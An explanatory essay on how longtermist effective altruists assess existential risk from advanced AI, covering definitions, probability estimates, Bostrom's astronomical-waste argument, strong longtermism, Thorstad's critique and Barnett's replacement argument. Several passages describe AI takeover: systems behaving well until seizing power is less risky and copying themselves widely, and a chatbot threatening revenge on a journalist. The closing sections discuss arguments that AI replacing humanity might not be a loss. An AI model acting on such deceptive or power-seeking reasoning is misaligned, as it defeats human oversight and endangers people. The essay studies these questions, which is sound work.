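# How longtermist effective altruists have assessed advanced AI risk and its likely outcomes

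## What longtermists mean by existential risk, and who has assessed AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. This has led them to causes as different as malaria, factory farming and pandemics. Many are also longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. Strong longtermists hold that the effect on the long-term future matters more than anything else in the most important decisions people make today.

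Longtermists worry most about existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Longtermists have counted advanced AI among these risks since the early 2000s, and many now rank it first. They also see large potential benefits. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, thinks advanced AI could bring unprecedented prosperity, but could also lead to extinction or leave humanity unable to shape its own future.

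### The people and institutions, from 2002 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks* (2002), he ranked the sudden disasters that might wipe out intelligent life, very roughly by probability. A "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the chance that the world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, an early statement of the ethical case for reducing existential risk, in 2003, and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In its own history, the institute counts effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment among the ideas it helped to start. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their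 developers intend.

Two books from the institute brought the concern to a wider public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) focused on the AI scenario. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covered existential risk as a whole and estimated a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century, well above Ord's figures for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute also worked closely with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences.

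The money came largely from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015 and became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also employed researchers, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who is now at the AI company Anthropic. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for this danger into six premises and gave each a probability.

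After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, discussion of AI risk moved from academia into government. Effective altruism was in trouble by then because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had just collapsed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the overall risk from AI had not clearly risen or fallen, since companies were racing more but governance had improved. The Future of Humanity Institute closed two months later. Its faculty at Oxford had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

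Other groups already working on these questions now organised themselves around AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it was putting more effort into AGI, roughly AI that can do most work humans can do, and less into building the EA community. It said companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, started the research group Forethought with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. The group's aims, according to its launch post, *Forethought*, were to avoid catastrophe and to reach "a really great future". In a May 2026 post on the effective altruism forum, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the longtermist Hutchinson observed that people who had once worked to prevent human extinction now often worried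 more about extreme concentrations of power.

Longtermists overlap with two other groups, AI safety researchers and rationalists, and outsiders often confuse the three. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under control, and may do so for the sake of future generations, their own children or a salary. Rationalists share an interest in reasoning well and gather around the website LessWrong. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, describes AI safety as a field with its own momentum and institutions, whose student groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Yet many leading figures in AI safety are at least close to the EA movement.

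Fear of AI does not depend on longtermism. *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, a pseudonymous essay from July 2022, complains that the longtermist label makes the danger seem abstract and far off, when it threatens the writer's own life and those of friends and family. So a high risk estimate from an AI safety researcher is evidence about the danger, but not necessarily about the researcher's view of the far future.

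These assessors belong to a small community. Bostrom and Ord were colleagues for years, and Carlsmith wrote his assessment at the movement's largest funder. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among strangers. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues, heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to distort his judgement in ways he cannot fully correct.

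### The terms, with a case of each

Bostrom's original definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half has caused most of the difficulty. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test it on a hypothetical totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to crush every rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. Anyone who equates existential catastrophe with extinction has to date the catastrophe to the eruption, although the regime did most of the damage when it took power.

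Bostrom's wording gives the better date here, but if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape, the loss may not be permanent, so nobody can tell when the regime takes over whether a catastrophe has occurred. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free humanity's future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. When the regime takes over, expected value falls from 100 to 5, which is a catastrophe. If the last chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second catastrophe.

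Carlsmith points out a problem with this repair. Learning that the universe is much smaller than people had thought would also lower the expected value of the future, but it would be odd to call that discovery an existential catastrophe. He leaves the problem open and uses a loose definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

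*Extinction* is easier to define, since it means the death of every human. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, notes that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. The regime above shows why it is not necessary. It is not sufficient because Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life from Earth in general, and MacAskill thinks that if a pandemic killed all humans, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

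Other writers use the term more loosely. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 critique from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), found that writers more often used it to mean extinction alone, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did on its website. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people who mean extinction to say "extinction risk".

*Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not anybody dies. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which a superintelligent AI takes charge, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved the giant panda.

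An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment may do little harm on its own. In 2023 Microsoft released a search chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist over a negative story. Ord calls the system badly misaligned, but adds that it was playing a character more than seeking vengeance.

In an *AI takeover*, misaligned systems seize control from humanity. Carlsmith describes AI systems that behave well long after their release because openly trying to seize power would still be too risky. By the time one of them did try, it might have spread so many copies of itself that humans could remove it only by an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet. Humanity could also be disempowered without such a seizure. MacAskill thinks that in most scenarios where humans lose control, people in general feel fine about it.

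In an *AI-enabled human takeover*, the AI may do exactly what its user wants. Davidson, who studies these cases at Forethought, asks whether a few people could use superhuman AI to seize a country, or even the world. For example, the executives of an AI company might use the systems they control to take over a government. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but Hutchinson points out that advanced AI might remove that limit, perhaps by copying the ruler's mind into a computer.

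### Why two numbers may not be comparable

People often quote a single "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. Two people's figures can match or differ widely whether or not they agree about what matters.

Estimates of existential risk depend heavily on which outcomes they count. In a single comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one by the same date that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. He also thinks that if AI does disempower humanity, humans would have a better than even chance, maybe 80% or more, of surviving past 2100. If that chance is 80%, a 10% risk of disempowerment implies only a 2% risk of extinction from disempowerment by that date. Another commenter replied that there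 are compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction. If those arguments are right, the two risks are much closer. Estimates also depend on which causes they include. Carlsmith counts catastrophes from power-seeking AI but not those in which AI empowers the wrong humans, so his figure does not estimate the total risk from AI.

The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was about 5% by 2070, while Ord's was one in ten over the century from 2020. These figures do not establish a disagreement, because a single view could produce both. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 4.8% over the 49 years to 2070 and 9.5% over a hundred years. The constant rate is a simplification, since most assessors expect the risk to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems.

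Then there are conditions, which tend to drop out when people quote a number. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that it would become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power. His other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%, which is the risk of catastrophe by 2070 *if* such AI becomes feasible by then. To get the unconditional risk, multiply by the chance that the condition holds:

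7.9% × 65% ≈ 5.1%

The full formula has a second term, for catastrophe in worlds where such AI never becomes feasible. Carlsmith's argument sets this term to zero, since AI that nobody can build cannot seize power. He invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. Someone who is now 95% sure that such systems will be feasible by 2070 gets an unconditional risk of 7.5%, close to the conditional figure. This substitution is slightly too simple, because when Carlsmith judged how hard alignment would be, he allowed that fifty years is a long time in which to make progress. People who expect the technology much sooner cannot count on having that long. Carlsmith had raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

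The essay on dying young shows how such a conversion can go wrong. Its author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, combined Carlsmith's 7.9% with a forecast of when AGI would arrive. He got a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years, against 5.3% from natural causes, which made AI 41% of his risk of dying young. But the 7.9% is the probability of permanent disempowerment, which some or all people might survive, and he treated it as the probability of death. A reader pointed out that he had also ignored the chance of dying from something else first, but correcting this changed the result only slightly. Correcting the confusion between disempowerment and death could matter far more, and would remove most of the 3.7% if MacAskill is right about who would survive.

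The last difference, and the hardest to see in a published figure, is whether an estimate accounts for what humanity is expected to do about the risk or assumes no further effort. Carlsmith's estimate accounts for expected efforts. He expects early failures to act as warnings and gives weight to regulation, market pressure and self-interest, all of which lower his number. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% if nobody does any more safety work and that the work they expect will halve it. One may publish 20% and the other 10%. Changes in an estimate over time can be ambiguous in a similar way. Ord, writing about climate change, distinguishes the risk that people removed by cutting emissions from the risk that never existed, as scientists learned from better measurements of how strongly the climate responds to carbon. A fall in somebody's estimate of AI risk could likewise mean that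 safety work is succeeding or that the danger was always smaller than it looked, and these explanations would lead to opposite decisions about whether to keep funding the work.

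## The ethical argument for putting existential risk first

How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. Longtermists think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone would make it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for putting existential risk first at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the reference article *Derek Parfit*, he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. With today's population of 8 billion, that war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing the rest would add only 80 million deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all the lives that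 might have followed.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to count those lives. He starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). By his estimate, an advanced civilisation could run 10⁴² computing operations a second with the resources of each star. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ a second. If minds can run on computers, the supercluster could support this many at once:

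10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

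This looks like an argument for hurrying. But a civilisation that destroys itself never settles space at all, and Bostrom shows that this matters far more than the date. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last a billion years and that each year of it would be equally valuable. A delay of one year then costs one year of value, while one extra percentage point of probability that settlement ever happens gains 1% of the whole:

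1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, counting future people. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says total utilitarians should accept a delay of "over 10 million" years in settling space to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. People today could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades, so a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Later writers have kept this conclusion but mostly dropped the concern with delay. According to a reference article also called *Astronomical waste*, they usually use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly.

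Bostrom summed up the advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impartial concern. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this rule, arguing that people may also be able to improve futures without such a catastrophe.

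### Which premises are utilitarian

People of any ethical outlook might question Bostrom's factual premises. He assumes that settling space is feasible, that the settlers' lives would be worth living, and that people now can change the odds.

His ethical premises are that value adds up across people, that a life counts the same whenever it takes place, and that creating a happy person is good in itself. He does not need the utilitarian view of what makes a life go well. Someone who values noble character or beauty as well as pleasure would reach the same conclusion if these goods also add up, or even if only one significant part of value does.

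Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting of future lives, but Greaves and MacAskill, in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), say that even a modest constant rate would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and a billion years of civilisation is worth about as much as one undiscounted century. Most moral philosophers reject such a rate because they see no reason why the date of someone's suffering should affect how much it matters.

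Philosophers disagree much more about the value of creating people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people, and nobody suffers from never having existed. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, reply that anyone who leans towards such a view might be mistaken and should therefore give possible people some weight. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and each gets 1% of the weight of a living person, together they count for as much as 10¹² living people, more than a hundred times the present population. But this reasoning weights moral theories by probability, as if they were forecasts, so a theory that someone thinks almost certainly false can determine what they do because more would be at stake if it were true.

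Ord gives other reasons in *The Precipice*. People living now inherited their knowledge and institutions from thousands of earlier generations, and he thinks they owe it to those generations to pass the inheritance on. He also thinks that a civilisation which gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, whatever the effect on total wellbeing. And if humans are the only beings in the universe capable of moral reasoning, their loss would matter on a cosmic scale. None of these arguments requires utilitarianism. But they also don't show that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, so they support making the prevention of extinction a high priority more readily than making it the only one.

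### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the far future, meaning everything from about a century onwards, should dominate the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. They think this holds even for many people who reject Bostrom's ethics. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

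To test this, they ask whether any spending does more expected good in the far future than mosquito nets that protect people from malaria do in the near future. The nets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that an action's effects fade over time by arguing that some states of the world, once reached, last for a very long time. Extinction is one, since humans would not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, since software can copy itself and does not age. Changing the probability of entering such a state therefore has an effect that does not fade.

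They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that risk by one hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. Their main estimate is that at least 10²⁴ people are still to come, in which case each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. Their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, the number who would live if humanity stayed on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives a century. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, still four thousand times as much as the same money spent on bed nets.

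On the cautious estimate, only AI safety work still supports the argument. Searching for the remaining large asteroids would save 0.00003 lives per $100 and preparing for pandemics would save 0.02, both fewer than the nets would save. This is a weakness because the evidence is strongest for the danger from asteroids, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence about the value of AI safety work.

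AI matters to their case for another reason. A person-affecting view gives little weight to the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. But an AI that seized power might go on to fill the galaxy with other AIs, which could be conscious. There would then be a vast population whether or not the takeover happened, and only its wellbeing would be in question. Greaves and MacAskill think most plausible views about population would favour making those lives better. (Matthew Barnett objects that AIs which replaced humanity might create as much value as humans would have done.)

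Besides claiming that some outcomes are better than others, Greaves and MacAskill argue that people have a duty to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high and the best option requires only a modest sacrifice and breaks no serious moral prohibition. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen sees strong grounds for rejecting the underlying principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant by comparison.

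He also appeals to the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so most people living under a bad policy would not have existed under a good one. That makes it hard to say that anyone has wronged them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to act on climate change, even though climate policy also changes who is born.

Other critics think that a huge number of tiny benefits cannot add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill point to a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, when one more soldier made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects. They admit in a footnote that their examples differ in one respect from the choice they are defending, because a donor who passes over the nets gives up the chance to save many identified people and the soldier did not.

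### How a high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Many longtermists believe that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. He grants total utilitarianism and the use of expected value, so his objection does not depend on a different ethical theory.

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v, and that each century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity reaches the end of this century with probability 1 − r, the end of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then the sum

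v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The value of the future becomes v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r. Subtract the original value, and the gain is

v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv

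The gain does not depend on the initial risk r. Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because two effects cancel. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save the world, but the saved world is worth less because it will probably perish soon anyway. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than one century's worth of value.

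Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further, because removing a tenth of a point of risk is a hundred times less valuable when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

Thorstad tries several ways of recovering the astronomical figure. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, and cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times as much. If every century has the same value, lowering a 20% risk by a tenth in all future centuries at once adds only five-ninths of one century's value.

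Bostrom's calculation leaves out the risk in later centuries. His percentage point is a change in the probability that humanity *ever* settles the stars. Removing a percentage point of this century's risk raises that probability by much less if humanity must first survive many more dangerous centuries.

The standard reply is that there are not many more. Longtermists such as Ord think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Let the perils last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

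fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part cannot exceed v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. That part shrinks quickly as N grows, because if humanity survives this century, it will probably die out in a later one. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
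|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the period of high risk must be short, and the risk afterwards must be extremely low. A civilisation that expects to last a billion years needs a risk of about one in ten million per century. Ord puts the present risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about one in ten thousand per century. Humanity would have to eliminate almost all the dangers it creates and most of the natural ones too.

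Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad asks how much any particular improvement could achieve. For example, a government responsible for 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect if it governed the whole world. He thinks this change could make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to that government, far less than the argument requires.

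In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people care less about further consumption as they grow richer and spend more on safety, until existential risk falls towards zero. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* notes that this result depends on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. Thorstad adds that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence able to conquer the Earth would very likely be able to subdue a few colonists on Mars too.

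He leaves the most relevant argument to a footnote, which is that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for instance if a single AI-run authority managed every other risk. Longtermists who expect AI to determine humanity's fate within decades can then say that N is 1 and the later risk is almost nil. This argument is coherent, but it relies on a forecast about the world after superintelligence, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk itself. Stability alone would not be enough, since a tyranny could also be stable.

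Even if existential risk stays high in every century, AI safety may still be worth funding. Suppose, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, that $1 billion spent on it reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Suppose also that the total risk is 20% a century and that each century has ten billion lives. By Thorstad's formula, the spending is then worth 500,000 lives, while the same money spent on bed nets would save 250,000. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate was 10¹⁹ lives. Thorstad's objection therefore leaves only a narrow case for AI safety, which a small change in the guesses could reverse.

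### Cluelessness and fanaticism

Nobody knows what the world will be like in a thousand years. Some critics conclude that people are clueless about the long-run effects of their actions and cannot base decisions on those effects.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the long-run effects of trivial choices are unpredictable. A trip to the shops may change which people are conceived for centuries to come, but nobody can tell whether the change will be for better or worse, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. They think AI safety research is different because researchers aim at a particular effect and are more likely to achieve it than its opposite.

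A harder case is the medieval longtermist, who might have spread Christianity by force, unaware that science and industry would matter far more to later generations. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a decision can be rational given what somebody knows, even if they would have decided differently had they known more. But that doesn't show that the decision will do any good. For example, Greaves and MacAskill count deflecting an asteroid among the benefits of detecting one, while Ord thinks research into deflection would be a bad idea, because people could use the same technology to steer asteroids towards the Earth.

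The probabilities may also be arbitrary. If 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only a thousandth of a percent of that risk, then AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets save. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of estimates unreasonable, but have no proof that it is wrong. They list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

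They say the same of fanaticism, the willingness to give up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. Suppose one option is certain to save a thousand lives, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

Refusing such gambles also has a drawback. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that starts with a certain, modest benefit and lowers its probability in very small steps, making the benefit much larger each time. Someone who accepts every step ends up taking a gamble with almost no chance of success, but avoiding this means stopping at a step where no benefit, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability.

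This may not have to be settled, because the chance of making a difference need not be tiny. Cyclists wear helmets against a risk of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride. Gregory Lewis, whose post Future Matters summarises, gives examples from aviation safety of society taking equally small probabilities seriously. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. This reasoning works for governments and large foundations. For a donor giving $10,000, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of making the difference at one in ten billion, and they are much less sure what to say about that case.

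The size of the future raises the same problem. A 0.01% credence that humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total, so an improbable scenario can account for nearly all the value at stake. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses one possible solution, that value has an upper limit and each further happy life adds less than the one before. This would explain why few people would swap a guaranteed future of a hundred billion happy people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But it would also remove the astronomical numbers that Bostrom started with.

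### Whether present people are reason enough

Some people who worry about AI think this philosophy is unnecessary because, if the danger is large and near, it threatens people who are already alive. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made this argument in 2022, and, according to Future Matters, the AI researcher Neel Nanda and the blogger Scott Alexander had made similar ones before him.

Suppose that a project lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. In expectation it saves

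8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 people

without counting anyone unborn. If the risk were high and the project cheap, hardly any moral view would oppose it.

At Greaves and MacAskill's rate of $1 billion for 0.001 percentage points, the project would cost $10 billion, or $12,500 per life. Rich countries often spend far more than that per life on safety. But the same $10 billion spent on bed nets would save 2.5 million people, so an effective altruist who cared only about people alive today would buy nets.

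That rate assumes a risk of 0.1%. If the risk were 10%, Ord's figure for unaligned AI, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, each life would cost $125 to save. The cost per life would be the same for both causes at a risk of about 0.3%. High risk estimates therefore strengthen the case based on present people, although they did not strengthen the longtermist case in Thorstad's simple model. However, these calculations favor AI safety because they assume that everyone would die in the catastrophe, whereas many might survive a takeover, and they ignore that nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them.

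The forecaster Eli Lifland made rough estimates of this kind, which Future Matters also reported. He found that work on existential risk was not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary global health work, and concluded that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, added that the best longtermist projects would become less cost-effective as funding grew.

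Longtermists' case depends heavily on the danger from AI. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that doubts about that danger may weaken the practical case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive.

People who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about how fast to develop it. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to hurry, because new technology might save them from old age. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would end ageing and disease, someone with this view should accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. By Bostrom's calculation, a total utilitarian should accept the same delay for a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

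## What would be lost if AI killed or displaced humanity

Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies most simply to extinction caused by something like an asteroid. If an asteroid killed everybody and complex life never evolved again, nobody from Earth would ever settle the stars. AI systems that killed everybody would still exist afterwards, and might settle the stars themselves. How bad an AI takeover would be therefore depends on what their civilisation would be worth, and on how many people would die, since a takeover might leave many alive.

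### Barnett's replacement argument

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls AI killing humanity a "catastrophe of replacement". He agrees that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But he thinks only one generation would bear the loss, because intelligent life from Earth could still spread through space. If he is right, the case for or against accelerating AI depends on whether AI is likely to harm living people more than it benefits them, and not on the trillions of future lives.

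He thinks it could give them a great deal. Most stories in which AI kills everyone assume the AI is extremely capable, and an AI able to wipe out humanity with microscopic machines could also use them to cure ageing. A reader named Aaron replied that these outcomes are not equally easy to reach, because curing ageing is a narrow goal, whereas humans might die as a side effect of almost any goal an AI pursued on a large enough scale.

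Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both answers follow from counting the living. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay costs at most 60 million lives, while ten points of extinction risk are worth 800 million. A decade's delay costs up to 600 million lives, and one point is worth 80 million. (Barnett puts the decade's deaths at nearly a billion, which is too high at the present death rate but doesn't affect his answer.)

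Someone who thought a short pause would make AI much safer could use the same sums to argue for one. Barnett favours acceleration because he also believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. He thinks AI is improving in the same way. But nobody could fix anything after a failure that killed everyone. Another reader, titotal, agreed that people learn from using a technology, but pointed out that they adapt more easily when it changes gradually, which is a reason not to speed it up.

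Barnett also distrusts very long forecasts. Housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so he gives little weight to claims about the next billion years. Charlie Guthmann replied that Barnett cannot claim ignorance about the harms while taking the benefits for granted. Even if AI invented new drugs instantly, Guthmann thinks they would take at least about seven years to win approval.

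The replacement argument assumes that the AI systems outlive humanity. Toby Tremlett described a case in which they don't, because somebody misuses technology to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI can keep itself running. With nobody to run the power stations, the AI would soon stop working too, and the loss would resemble that from human extinction by an asteroid.

David Denkenberger's objection applies even if the AI systems survive. The long-term stakes vanish only if an AI-run future would be worth almost exactly as much as a human-run one, to within one part in a billion or less. Barnett answered that this assumes that preventing a takeover now would secure human control for billions of years. If humans are going to lose control eventually, prevention buys them a period that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that they probably will lose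 it, but said that anything less than certainty leaves the stakes astronomical. Take Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, and suppose that an AI-run future would be worth 1% less than a human-run one. If preventing a takeover had a one in a billion chance of keeping humans in control for good, it would be worth

10²⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹³ lives,

or more than a thousand times the present population. This doesn't settle who should be in control. If an AI-run future would be worth 1% *more*, the same calculation would favour letting the takeover happen.

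### What an AI civilisation would be worth

Bostrom described a future of great wealth and technology with nobody conscious in it as "a Disneyland without children". If AI systems had no experiences, a total utilitarian would see little value in a galaxy full of them. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion, since he sees no reason why brain cells should produce moral value and computers could not. Dylan Richardson finds conscious AI plausible but doubts that its mind would be much like a human's. It might have only brief experiences that end when a task ends, which Richardson puts at 50% but calls a random guess. Or its experiences might be bursts of agony that stop only when humans give it positive feedback.

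In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post from April 2024, Barnett argued that conscious AI systems with goals their developers did not intend could be more utilitarian than humans. His reasons were that few humans are utilitarians, that AI systems might well care about consciousness, and that they would learn human moral concepts from the human writing used to train them.

A critic who works on AI safety replied that most of the future's value would come from whoever deliberately set out to create good lives. Deliberate effort could produce far more wellbeing per computer than ordinary economic activity, so it would matter less that most humans are selfish. The critic imagined the owners of 90% of the world's wealth spending it on status symbols, such as land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The altruists who own the other 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply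 and use it to create good lives.

Barnett objected that happiness is worth just as much when somebody creates it for selfish reasons. He also suggested that a vast population of AI systems with modest incomes could contain more wellbeing than a small population of very rich humans. The critic doubted that AI systems trained by current methods would want experiences for themselves, and expected them to care instead about causing particular outcomes in the world.

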